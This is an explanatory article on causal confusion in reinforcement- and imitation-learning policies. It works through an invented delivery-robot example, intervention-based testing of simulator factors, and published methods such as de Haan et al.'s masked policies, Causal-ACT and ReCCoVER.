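# Causal confusion in learned policies: testing simulator factors and estimating their effect on return

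## How a policy trained in a simulator can rely on the wrong cue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. At every step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode (one attempt at the task), and training changes the policy to increase the mean return. Many authors discount later rewards. In the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) multiply each reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 1, the return is the plain sum.

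Trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks things, so engineers often train the policy in a simulator and then load it onto the robot. A simulator factor is any property of the simulated world that they can set, such as friction, lighting, an object's mass or a sensor's delay. The policy's behaviour or return usually differs somewhat between the simulator and the real system, a difference called the sim-to-real gap.

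Part of the gap can come from causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that correlates with the right action during training but does not make that action right. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a manipulation policy that might associate a table's texture with the location of the objects on it, and a walking policy that might use shadow patterns to infer the terrain. Both cues come from the simulator's rendering software, and the real robot will not encounter them.

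### A delivery robot and a shiny floor

This example and its numbers are invented. A delivery robot must stop at a dock. Half the floors in its simulator are slippery and half are grippy. The scene designers usually gave the slippery floors a wet-looking shine and left the grippy ones matt, so the finish matches the grip in 90% of episodes. After training, the policy brakes early on shiny floors and late on matt ones. It does not use friction itself, and its return depends on the floor.

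| | Matt floor (brakes late) | Shiny floor (brakes early) |
|---|---|---|
| Grippy floor | 10 | 8 |
| Slippery floor | 2 | 9 |

On a grippy floor, the robot docks fastest by braking late, and braking early wastes a little time. On a slippery floor, braking early works nearly as well, but braking late makes the robot slide past the dock.

Shine is a nuisance factor: it changes neither the dynamics of the task (how the robot slides) nor the reward. A sound policy's return should therefore not depend on shine, but this policy's return does. Its mean return is 9.05 in the simulator. In a building where shine is unrelated to slipperiness and all four cells of the table are equally common, the mean falls to 7.25. If every real floor is matt, the robot's return is 10 on half of the floors and 2 on the other half, so the mean is 6.0.

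Suppose a different policy senses friction directly, for example from wheel slip in the first metre. It brakes late on grippy floors and early on slippery ones, whatever they look like, and gets an average return of 9.5 in the simulator and in both buildings.

A developer who looks only at the simulator sees a mean return of 9.05 for the shine policy, which is a good score, and doesn't have the friction policy's 9.5 to compare it with. The score doesn't show which cue the policy used. If the finish matches the grip in a share *p* of episodes on either kind of floor, the shine policy's mean return is 5 + 4.5*p*. At *p* = 0.9 this gives 9.05, and only one episode in ten can distinguish the two policies, so the average largely hides the difference. At *p* = 1 both policies have a mean return of 9.5, and no number of further episodes from that simulator could distinguish them. Gupta, Rudner and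 colleagues (2023) write in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that such a policy "may falsely appear to be optimal during training".

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues measured how far training return can overstate a policy's performance at test time. They used CartPole, a standard test in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They added eight extra inputs to the four physical quantities that describe the cart and pole. The extra inputs encoded the best action during training and turned into noise at test time. A policy trained on all twelve inputs with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm, averaged 416 in training conditions and 15 at test time. A policy that received only the four physical quantities scored 500 both times. In a variant with a heavier pole, the policy with the extra inputs scored higher in training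 (490 against 346) but far lower at test time (14 against 347), so choosing by training return would have selected the policy that fails.

The result is limited because the researchers planted a strong shortcut themselves and built the robust policy by hiding from it the eight inputs they already knew were useless. A developer with a real simulator doesn't know in advance which inputs are useless, and needs a way to find out which factors matter.

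### Forcing a factor to a value

Comparing the mean returns of the simulator's episodes on shiny and matt floors gives a badly wrong estimate of the effect of shine, and even the sign is wrong. For the shine policy, the mean is 8.9 on shiny floors and 9.2 on matt ones, which would suggest that shine lowers the return by 0.3 points. But shiny floors in this simulator are mostly slippery, and slippery floors allow a slightly lower return even when the robot does the right thing. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the finish with the effect of the grip. Slipperiness is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the factor under study and the return.

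To say what the right comparison would be, one needs a description of what causes what. A structural causal model supplies it: a set of variables, each computed by a function from its direct causes and from independent random noise. For the robot there are four variables. *S* is 1 if the floor is slippery, *T* is 1 if it is shiny, *B* is 1 if the robot brakes early, and *R* is the return. *U*₁ is a fair coin, and *U*₂ is a biased coin that comes up 1 nine times in ten. With *g* standing for the table of returns above, the model is

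$$S := U_1, \qquad T := \begin{cases} S & \text{if } U_2 = 1 \\ 1-S & \text{if } U_2 = 0 \end{cases}, \qquad B := T, \qquad R := g(S,B).$$

An intervention, written do(*T* = 1), sets a variable to a chosen value. Deng and colleagues describe this as replacing the equation that normally determines the variable with a constant and leaving all other equations unchanged. Under do(*T* = 1), every floor is shiny, but half are still slippery because the finish does not affect the grip. If we instead select only the episodes in which the floor happens to be shiny, 90% of the floors are slippery.

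The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference in mean return between two forced settings:

$$\text{ACE} = E[R \mid do(T=1)] - E[R \mid do(T=0)].$$

Here *E* is the mean over a stated distribution of all the other factors. If half the floors are slippery, the shine policy's mean return is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 with shine forced on and (10 + 2)/2 = 6.0 with it forced off, so the ACE of shine is +2.5. The friction policy's mean return is 9.5 in both settings, so the ACE is 0.

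The positive sign means that this policy's return depends on shine, which it should not, rather than that shine is good for robots. On slippery floors, shine adds 7 points because it triggers the early braking that the floor requires. On grippy floors, it subtracts 2. The average is +2.5 if the two kinds of floor are weighted equally, but it changes with the weights. If a share *q* of the floors were slippery, the ACE would be 9*q* − 2, which is zero when two floors in nine are slippery. The policy would be just as confused, but a developer who looked only at the average would have passed it. A zero ACE is reassuring only if the effect is also near zero on each kind of floor, as it is for the friction policy.

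Reversals like the one between −0.3 and +2.5 also occur outside robotics. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2024) describes a hypothetical clinic with two treatments, one better than the other. Physicians give the better treatment only to the oldest fifth of patients and the worse one to everyone else. The better treatment would cure the youngest 40% of patients, and the worse one would cure a smaller group, say the youngest 30%. In the clinic's records, the recovery rate is then 0% for the better treatment and 37.5% for the worse one. If all patients received the same treatment, the rates would be 40% and 30%.

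Engineers can also mistake the cause when they diagnose a robot's failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. One diagnostic method, Demo-SCORE, trains classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones. It appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which only accompanied them, when the actual cause was the white background. Another method, Cupid, looked for the demonstrations that drove the failures. After the data were rebalanced using Cupid's results, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials.

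### Why trial and error does not prevent it

Deng and colleagues argue that a reinforcement-learning agent can rely on the wrong cue even though it chooses its own actions. They accept that an agent trained on-policy, meaning it learns only from what its current policy does, can learn the effects of its actions. For example, it can brake early or late and see what happens. In their view this is not enough, because other variables in the situation also affect the outcome, and those variables may appear in fixed combinations during training.

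Suppose the robot tries both ways of braking in the simulator. On shiny floors, early braking earns an average return of 8.9 and late braking 2.8. On matt floors, late braking earns 9.2 and early braking 8.1. These are true causal effects of braking, so braking early on shiny floors and late on matt ones is the best policy for an agent that attends only to the finish. But the effects hold for a simulator in which the finish matches the grip nine times in ten. The robot varies its braking but never the floor's finish, so its own exploration doesn't break the link between finish and grip. Where the two are unrelated, early braking averages 8.5 on either finish and late braking 6.0, so a robot that always braked early would do better than this one.

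Training can produce a policy that relies on shine even though one that relied on friction would get a return of 9.5. Gupta and colleagues attribute this kind of error largely to the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a neural network, uses any correlation that lowers the training error, even an imperfect one, and the real causes are hard to extract from camera images. For example, a bright reflection is visible at once, while wheel slip has to be worked out from several readings. They tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, on tasks built to contain misleading correlations. Longer training on uniformly drawn data reduced the confusion, but drawing the steps about which the model was uncertain more often reduced it with far fewer samples. So the rare episodes that contradict the cue can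 correct a policy, provided that there are some and that training gives them enough weight.

A scene-builder's habit created the correlation in the robot's simulator, but correlations can also come from the real world. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic do not cause each other; both depend on the position of the sun and people's routines. A simulator that accurately copies these conditions also reproduces the correlation, and a policy trained in it may fail on the night of a big event, when the roads are dark but busy.

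A policy can also create a misleading correlation itself, even when the simulator's settings contain none. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. It earns +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, less 0.1 for every step. Once the agent has settled on one path for green and another for purple, its position reveals the signal, so the network can rely on position instead of remembering it. An agent that reaches the green goal by following this policy always earns +1 for it, but an agent placed there by an intervention earns +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

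The researchers tested this by adding a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO at first improved in both the original maze and the icy one. As they committed to fixed paths, their return on the ice fell while their return in training stayed high. DQN, which learns from a stored mixture of older and newer experience, kept its performance on the ice when it stored 100,000 steps but lost some of it when it stored 10,000. Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones protected PPO from this drop in the maze, but random noise was not enough in another of their environments, where the agent has to fetch a key before it opens a door.

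*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) adds an explanation of how the network learns the habit. A batch of training data often contains only one of several situations that the network has begun to treat as the same, so training on that batch doesn't penalise the network for treating them alike. Training on the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average from that state) gives relatively more weight to the unusual cases, and agents trained this way in three small environments coped with being moved off their path. All this evidence comes from grid worlds a few cells wide, and Suau and colleagues say they did not study how far the effect extends to realistic tasks.

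### Running the experiment in the simulator

The engineer can change the floor's finish, which the agent cannot do. A simulator is a program that computes the next state from the current state, the action and some random noise. Hardt and Recht note in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that such a system is formally equivalent to a structural causal model. The engineer can therefore intervene on the simulated world by editing the code. They freeze the trained policy, remove the line that ties the finish to the grip, and pick the finish by coin toss at the start of each episode.

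This is a randomised experiment. The coin ignores everything else, so no other variable can influence the factor. *Quantifying Error in the Presence of Confounders for Causal Inference* (2019) notes that the difference in means then equals the ACE. Sorting the shine policy's episodes by finish gave −0.3 before, but now gives +2.5. A hundred episodes for each finish would be enough to detect an effect of that size clearly, since the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4. The engineer can also run each scene twice with identical random numbers, once shiny and once matt, to see the +7 and the −2 floor by floor. This is possible only in a simulator, because elsewhere nobody can replay the same moment with one thing changed.

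The alternative is to estimate the effect from logged episodes by statistical adjustment, which assumes that the log records every relevant confounder. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* stresses that no sample can confirm this assumption. The book cites reviews in medicine that found observational studies and randomised trials broadly agreed, but also a large comparison in online advertising where observational methods often failed to reproduce the experimental results, even after adjusting for extensive user data.

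Randomising in the simulator avoids that assumption but requires others. The result describes the policy's behaviour in the simulator, and applies to the real world only as far as the simulator gets the relevant physics right. It covers only factors that the simulator includes and that someone thought to vary. If real docks have a painted stripe that no simulated dock has, editing the finish won't show how the policy reacts to the stripe. An ACE of +2.5 also doesn't predict the loss in a particular building, because that depends on how often slippery floors there look matt, which someone has to measure separately.

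## The 2019 imitation-learning experiments that named causal confusion

The term causal confusion comes from imitation learning, where a policy learns from an expert's recorded behaviour instead of from rewards. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's actions from the expert's observations. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed that a cloned policy can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings and still fail once it takes control. They also call the problem "causal misidentification".

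"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" illustrates the problem with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets the whole camera image, and the other gets the image with the dashboard blacked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light predicts the expert's next action very well, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks have low error on the recordings. On the road, the first never starts braking for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. The second can use only the view through the windscreen, and it drives well.

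The brake light is an effect of braking, but it looks like a cause because the previous state and action influence both the light and the expert's current action. In the terms used for the delivery robot, they are a confounder. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose the mistake, because the light follows the expert's braking in those recordings too. The link changes only when the learner's own actions start to determine the light.

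Besides their thought experiment about a car, de Haan and colleagues point to a real result from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to imitate expert driving in the video game GTA V. A policy that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse, covering a distance of 145 against 269 and needing 2.94 interventions against 1.30. It also had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the spread in collisions was almost as large as the averages. Wang and colleagues had not blamed causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues inferred it because the extra information improved prediction but worsened driving.

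### Planting the cue in five tasks

To study the failure in a controlled setting, de Haan and colleagues modified five standard tasks to include a signal that plays the same role as the brake light. The tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The researchers trained an expert on each task by reinforcement learning and recorded its behavior.

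The planted cue was the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, it was one or more extra, unlabeled numbers among the learner's inputs. In the Atari games, it was a small digit drawn on the screen. A control policy with the same architecture learned from the same demonstrations, but with random noise in place of the extra numbers in MountainCar and Hopper, and with the original screen in the Atari games.

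All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The control policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while the policies with the cue needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the cue predicted the expert's actions better than the control did but scored lower when it played.

The usual causal-discovery algorithms can fail to find the misleading input in recordings of the expert. They check whether an input still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. When de Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, position, velocity and the previous action each carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action when taken alone. Given the previous state and action, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so by this test the expert would appear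 to ignore all three. This happens because the car's position and velocity follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they add no information once those are known. Many control tasks have at least some inputs like this, so the researchers turned to interventions.

### One network for every mask

The method has three steps. The first step describes each observation as a list of separate variables, $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$. MountainCar and Hopper observations already come in this form. For the Atari games, the researchers trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the image, with a penalty that pushes each number to describe a different aspect of the scene. It compressed each Pong or Enduro frame into 30 numbers.

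The second step trains a policy for every possible answer to the question of which variables the expert uses. Each variable either influences the expert's action or doesn't, so a candidate causal graph is a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones, or in other words a mask. There are $2^n$ masks: 8 for MountainCar, and 16,384 for Hopper with its 11 original inputs and 3 past actions. Training a separate network for each would soon become impossible, so de Haan and colleagues trained one network $f_\phi$ on all of them, by minimising

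$$E_G\left[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\big)\right].$$

Each training example gets a new random mask $G$, which hides each variable independently with probability 1/2. The product $X \odot G$ sets the hidden variables to zero, and the network also receives $G$ itself, which distinguishes a hidden variable from one whose value is zero. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from the expert's action $A$. After training, fixing $G$ gives a policy $\pi_G$ that uses only the variables $G$ leaves visible. In MountainCar, the mask 110 gives a policy that uses position and velocity but not the previous action.

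All of these policies come from the recordings alone, and the recordings aren't enough to tell which one is right. In the third step, the researchers identify the right one by what they call targeted intervention.

### Scoring the masks

In the first version of this step, the computer runs the policy and records its return. It draws a mask, plays one episode with $\pi_G$, adds the pair (mask, return) to a list, and fits a linear regression of the returns on the masks. The regression gives each variable a weight $w_i$, which is positive if episodes in which the policy saw that variable tended to go better. The weights then determine how likely the next mask is to include each variable:

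$$p(G) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(G_i), \qquad p(G_i = 1) = \sigma(w_i/\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_i/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the search settles. All the weights start at zero, so each variable initially has a 0.5 probability of being included in the mask. As an invented example, suppose that after a few episodes of MountainCar the weights are 20 for position, 15 for velocity and −10 for the previous action, with $\tau = 10$. The next mask includes these variables with probabilities 0.88, 0.82 and 0.27, so the mask 110, which keeps only position and velocity, is drawn 53% of the time. The method finally returns the most probable mask, which keeps every variable with a positive weight. The code that de Haan and colleagues released for MountainCar implements this method with a temperature of 10 and one episode per update, and its instructions suggest ten updates.

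The linear form makes the search feasible because Hopper needs 14 weights instead of 16,384 separate scores, but it relies on the assumption that each variable contributes to the return independently of the others.

The second version asks the expert what it would do in selected states. To find these states, the computer drives with randomly masked policies and picks the states where those policies disagree most, since a state where they all agree cannot help tell them apart. The regression then works as before, but uses each mask's error against the expert's answers instead of its return.

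Unlike the intervention on the shiny floor, these interventions leave the simulated world unchanged and change which inputs the policy can use. A weight $w_i$ resembles the average causal effect (ACE) of showing the policy variable $i$ instead of hiding it, but the researchers use it only to rank masks. The search soon concentrates on promising masks, so a weight can be based on only a few episodes, and the method gives no error bar for it. The method selects the mask with the highest predicted return and does not estimate the ACE of any simulator factor.

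Scoring masks by return also depends on where the episodes take place, because it identifies the right mask only where the misleading cue no longer works. In the brake-light example, running the policy is enough to break the misleading correlation, since the light now shows the learner's own braking and a policy that follows it does badly. Running the delivery robot's policy in the original simulator would not be enough, because a mask that leaves only shine visible would get a return only slightly lower than one that leaves only wheel slip visible.

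### What the interventions achieved

In MountainCar and Hopper, scoring masks by return brought the policy close to the control's reward within tens of episodes, and de Haan and colleagues checked that the chosen mask was correct. In an earlier workshop version, they reported that finding the right one of MountainCar's eight masks took about four runs on average in random order, and two when they first tried the masks that best explained the recordings. This ordering helped less in Hopper, where the true mask ranked only 743rd of 16,384 before any intervention, and uniform sampling did nearly as well in the final paper.

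They compared the method with three others:

- Dropout trains the same network on random masks but then shows it every variable. It helped in both tasks, though much less than choosing a mask.
- DAgger repeatedly asks the expert what to do in the states that the learner reaches, and retrains on the answers. It needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to match a policy cloned without the cue. The masked policy beat it with far fewer queries.
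- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains the policy in the environment until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. The planted cue did not harm it, but it took about 1,500 episodes in Hopper.

For the Atari games, the researchers ran 1,000 scoring episodes. The table gives the mean reward of the resulting policies, all of which take the β-VAE's encoding of the game as input.

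| | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Digit on screen | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Digit on screen, dropout | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Digit on screen, mask chosen by return | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

The chosen mask recovers nearly all of the loss in Pong, about half in Enduro, and more than all of it in UpNDown. The encoding itself also lowers scores. Policies that saw the original screen scored 15.0 in Pong, 39.5 in Enduro and 80.9 in UpNDown. To see what the Pong mask hid, the researchers replaced the hidden numbers with random values and redrew the frame. The digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles did not move.

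Querying the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues say this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays.

The method also needs each input to represent a separate variable. In one test, the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each number mixed position, velocity and previous action. A mask therefore could not hide the previous action without also hiding part of the position. After 30 scoring episodes, the mean return was −145 with the mixed inputs and −137 with the separate ones. With 20 expert queries, it was −165 and −140 respectively.

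The main limitation, which De Haan and colleagues acknowledge, is that they saw signs of causal confusion in realistic driving but validated their remedy only in simpler synthetic settings built to resemble it. In the reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), one referee asked whether it is safe to run partly correct policies in the real world just to score them, and whether a human expert can reliably say what they would do in a state they are only shown. Using a simulator removes the first concern, and most of the second if the expert is itself a program.

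### Policies that copy their own last action

In all of the 2019 experiments, the misleading cue was the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied that case by itself in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and called it the copycat problem. At a red light that turns green, the expert brakes for many frames and then accelerates for many frames, so a policy that always repeats the previous action is right on every frame but one. When that policy drives the car, it never leaves the light. Experimenters don't have to add the cue, because two successive camera frames usually show the previous action.

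They tested this on six simulated robots, giving the policy joint positions from the last two frames but no velocities. For each policy, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The cloned policies were much more predictable than the expert on every robot. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.00107 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The clone tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward in the tasks where it was most repetitive compared with the expert.

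Their remedy uses only the recordings. An encoder $E$ turns the recent observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ turns the features into an action. A third network $D$, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features, and training rewards the encoder for making it fail:

$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; E\left[\ell(F(e_t), a_t) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\, \ell(D(\mu_t, a_t), a_{t-1})\right].$$

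The first term is ordinary cloning. The second charges the encoder for every bit of information it passes on, and the third is the adversary's error, with $\mu_t$ the mean of the features. The adversary also receives the correct current action $a_t$. Without that, the encoder would have to delete everything about the previous action, including whatever it shares with the right next action, and the policy could no longer predict well. Wen and colleagues compared the result with the 2019 method, which they allowed 100 interactions with the environment:

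| Mean reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 | 565 |
| 2019 masked policy | 145 | 474 | 714 | could not run |
| Adversarial training | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 | 671 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 | 4,963 |

The masked policy did worse than plain cloning on these three robots. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the encoding step, which failed to separate the many inputs into independent variables. Their method still falls far short of the expert on Humanoid, and they had not yet found a significant improvement with image inputs. It also requires the developer to know the misleading cue in advance, whereas the search over masks was meant to discover it.

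That assumption can fail even when the cue is well known. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied the last velocity command. When its developers withheld that command, the policy began to rely on the measured velocity, which carries much the same information.

### Choosing the starting state

A developer who doesn't know the cue and can't score policies by return or query the expert may still control how each demonstration begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a masking method that relies on this control. In the middle of an episode, nearly all variables correlate because they share a past. At the first step, the only shared past is whatever set up the episode, and drawing the starting state at random removes the setup's influence on that state.

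The researchers encode images with a β-VAE, as de Haan and colleagues did, and record expert episodes from random starting states. For each encoded variable, they look for a state variable, such as the cart's position, that is statistically related both to the encoded variable at the first step and to some expert action within the next few steps. If there is none, the expert cannot be using that encoded variable to learn about the state, and the method permanently hides the variable.

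Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough episodes, this almost never hides a variable the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert's policy doesn't change over time and uses only information about the true state. Even then, some misleading variables may stay visible.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tested its method on two simulated tasks. The previous action was shown by a coloured square in the corner of the image in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and by the position of a red dot in Reacher, which uses a two-jointed arm. The method hid the variable that encoded the square, and in both tasks the resulting policy clearly outperformed plain behavioural cloning. In CartPole it came close to a policy trained with a white patch over the corner. A gap remained in Reacher, probably because the β-VAE had not fully separated the dot from the arm.

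This method is closer to the shiny-floor experiment than the 2019 method is, because the researchers randomise part of the world. But they use the randomisation to decide which inputs to hide, and don't measure an effect on return. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) classes this method and the copycat work as heuristic or environment-specific remedies.

### Masks for a two-armed robot

Other researchers applied the mask to different policies. ReCCoVER, a test of trained agents in altered environments, reused the masked policy for reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to robot manipulation in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*. Their version, Causal-ACT, builds on the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a network of about 84 million parameters that receives camera images and joint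 positions and outputs the next 100 motor commands at once.

Instead of the β-VAE, they use a standard image network that turns each frame into 153,600 features. During training, a random mask switches each feature on or off. ACT receives the mask and the features left on, and learns to reproduce the expert's commands. The search over masks uses the 2019 method that scores by return, and it runs for 50 episodes.

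The task takes place in simulation. One arm must pick up a red cube and hand it to the other, and the return runs from 1 to 4 depending on how far the robot gets. All demonstrations included six other cubes, always in the same places and colours. The test removed them. Chen and colleagues averaged three training runs, with 50 test episodes each:

| Share of episodes | Touched | Lifted | Handed over |
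|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, six extra cubes present | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| ACT, extra cubes removed | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT, extra cubes present | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Causal-ACT, extra cubes removed | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Removing objects irrelevant to the task eliminated three quarters of ACT's successes and about one in seven of Causal-ACT's. Causal-ACT took 65 minutes to train, compared with 55 for ACT. The paper's text gives 0.88 for the last hand-over figure, but that is the share of episodes in which the arm touched the cube.

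The researchers also compared Causal-ACT with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated scene during training, in this case the number, position and colour of the extra cubes. With one to six cubes equally likely, ACT succeeded in 91% of hand-overs, better than Causal-ACT. When the training scenes always had six cubes, ACT succeeded in 34%. So randomisation worked better when the training scenes resembled the test scene, but unlike Causal-ACT, it needed new demonstrations.

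It is less clear how much of the gain comes from finding the right causes. A randomly chosen mask, with no search, raised hand-overs from 23% to 48%, so training on random masks accounts for much of the improvement, and the search added the rest. But 50 returns are too few to determine 153,600 separate weights, so the winning mask is better understood as one that happened to work well than as showing what the expert attends to. Showing the network every feature gave 2% hand-overs, probably because that mask almost never appeared in training.

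Chen and colleagues argue that the features need not be separate variables, and they prove that the expert's action is still a well-defined function of its true causes when the features influence one another. The proof does not establish whether a mask can isolate those causes, which was the difficulty in the rotated MountainCar. They also do not specify whether the 50 scoring episodes included the extra cubes. If the episodes did include them, the cubes were always in place, so the return was little help in rejecting a mask that relied on them. Otherwise, the search had already used the test scene, which makes the comparison with plain ACT less fair than it appears.

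## ReCCoVER, a test of trained agents in altered environments

The 2019 masks hid inputs from a policy without changing its environment. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) combined masks with changes to the environment to check a reinforcement-learning agent before deployment. Their algorithm, ReCCoVER (Recognizing Causal Confusion for Verifiable and Explainable Reinforcement Learning), puts the trained agent into situations where a familiar correlation no longer holds, then compares it with policies that ignore some of the inputs.

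Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the problem with a medical system that assigns urgent care. The system learns to associate arm pain with heart attacks, and then recommends emergency care for a patient with a minor arm injury. Arm pain should not affect the decision about a patient who is having a heart attack, but it does matter for one who has hurt an arm. They argue that the right mask can change from state to state, so they examine states one at a time, whereas de Haan and colleagues searched for one mask to use throughout an episode.

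### The procedure

The method first picks the states worth checking. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the mean return that the agent collects from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy $\pi$. A state is critical if its value is higher than that of every state the agent can reach from it with one action:

$$S_c = \{\, s : V_\pi(s) > V_\pi(s') \text{ for all } s' \in T_s \,\},$$

where $T_s$ is the set of those next states. Such peaks tend to lie just before a reward, because a reward the agent has already collected no longer counts towards its future return.

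One network then learns the comparison policies, one for every mask, as in the 2019 work, but it learns from reward, using DQN, instead of from an expert's recordings. Throughout each episode, the network receives only one sampled subset of the features.

The third step alters the critical states. The alteration do($f \to v$; $s_c$) starts an episode in the critical state $s_c$ with feature $f$ forced to the value $v$. If one feature causes another, forcing the effect breaks the correlation between them, but forcing the cause may not, because the effect can change with it. With $N$ features that take $M$ values each, there are $N \cdot M$ possible alterations per state, and Gajcin and Dusparic keep only those that lead to a state with novelty above 0.9. To measure novelty, they record the agent's ordinary episodes and count how often each state $s$ occurs, $n(s)$. The novelty of $s$ is $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$,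 or 1 if it never occurs. A state visited twice has a novelty of 0.71, so only states that the agent visited at most once pass the filter.

Finally, the agent and all the comparison policies run for $k$ steps in each altered environment $A$. ReCCoVER reports causal confusion if some feature subset $G'$ gives a policy with a much higher return $R^k$:

$$R^k(A, \pi) \ll R^k(A, \pi_{G'}).$$

A person then works out which part of the state space the flagged environments have in common and has the agent rely on the features in $G'$ there.

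### A taxi and a traffic light

The first experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid in which a taxi picks up a passenger and delivers them. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for a pick-up and 20 for a delivery. It observes its two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Gajcin and Dusparic added a fifth feature, a description of the passenger that strongly influences where the passenger wants to go. They produced a confused policy by replacing the destination with random values during training, so that the policy had to use the description instead.

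In the second experiment, the agent drives a car that follows another car past a traffic light to a goal. It loses 1 point per step and 10 for a collision or running a red light, either of which ends the episode. It gains 10 points for crossing the light correctly and 10 for reaching the goal. This time the researchers randomised the light's colour during training, and the policy learned to copy the car in front, which works as long as the other driver obeys the light.

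They then trained a corrected policy for each task, using the features ReCCoVER had proposed, and ran the test again. Each run used 100 recorded episodes.

| | Taxi, confused | Taxi, corrected | Traffic, confused | Traffic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | 920 | 916 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Critical states | 16 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean number of altered environments per critical state | 8.81 | 8.43 | 14 | 15 |
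| Critical states with confusion detected | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four flagged taxi states are the four in which the taxi is about to drop the passenger off. All the damaging alterations changed the destination in these states. The confused policy did poorly, and the policy that saw the destination but not the description did much better. The test found nothing wrong in the states where the taxi is about to pick somebody up, because the destination doesn't matter yet. The proposed remedy was therefore to ignore the description only once the passenger is aboard, and to use the coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination from then on.

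In the flagged environment of the traffic task, the agent is at a red light while the car in front drives on. The confused policy follows that car through the light. The better policy, whose input includes the light's colour but not the other car's action, stops. It could not drive the whole route, though, because avoiding a collision requires knowing what the car ahead is doing. So the corrected policy uses the other car's action everywhere except at a red light, where it uses the light's colour instead.

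Gajcin and Dusparic report which states failed but not the returns. The reward rules nearly determine the returns for the traffic light, where each policy ran for one step and the reward is −10 for running the light and −1 for waiting. The taxi policies ran for three steps, and the rules do not fully determine their returns. In the standard game, Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, the four stops are too far apart for any policy to deliver the passenger to a new destination in three steps, so the best possible return is −3. The confused policy can do worse only if a wrong drop-off carries an extra penalty. The standard game gives −10 for an illegal drop-off, so three attempts would return −30, but the description of the modified game mentions no such penalty.

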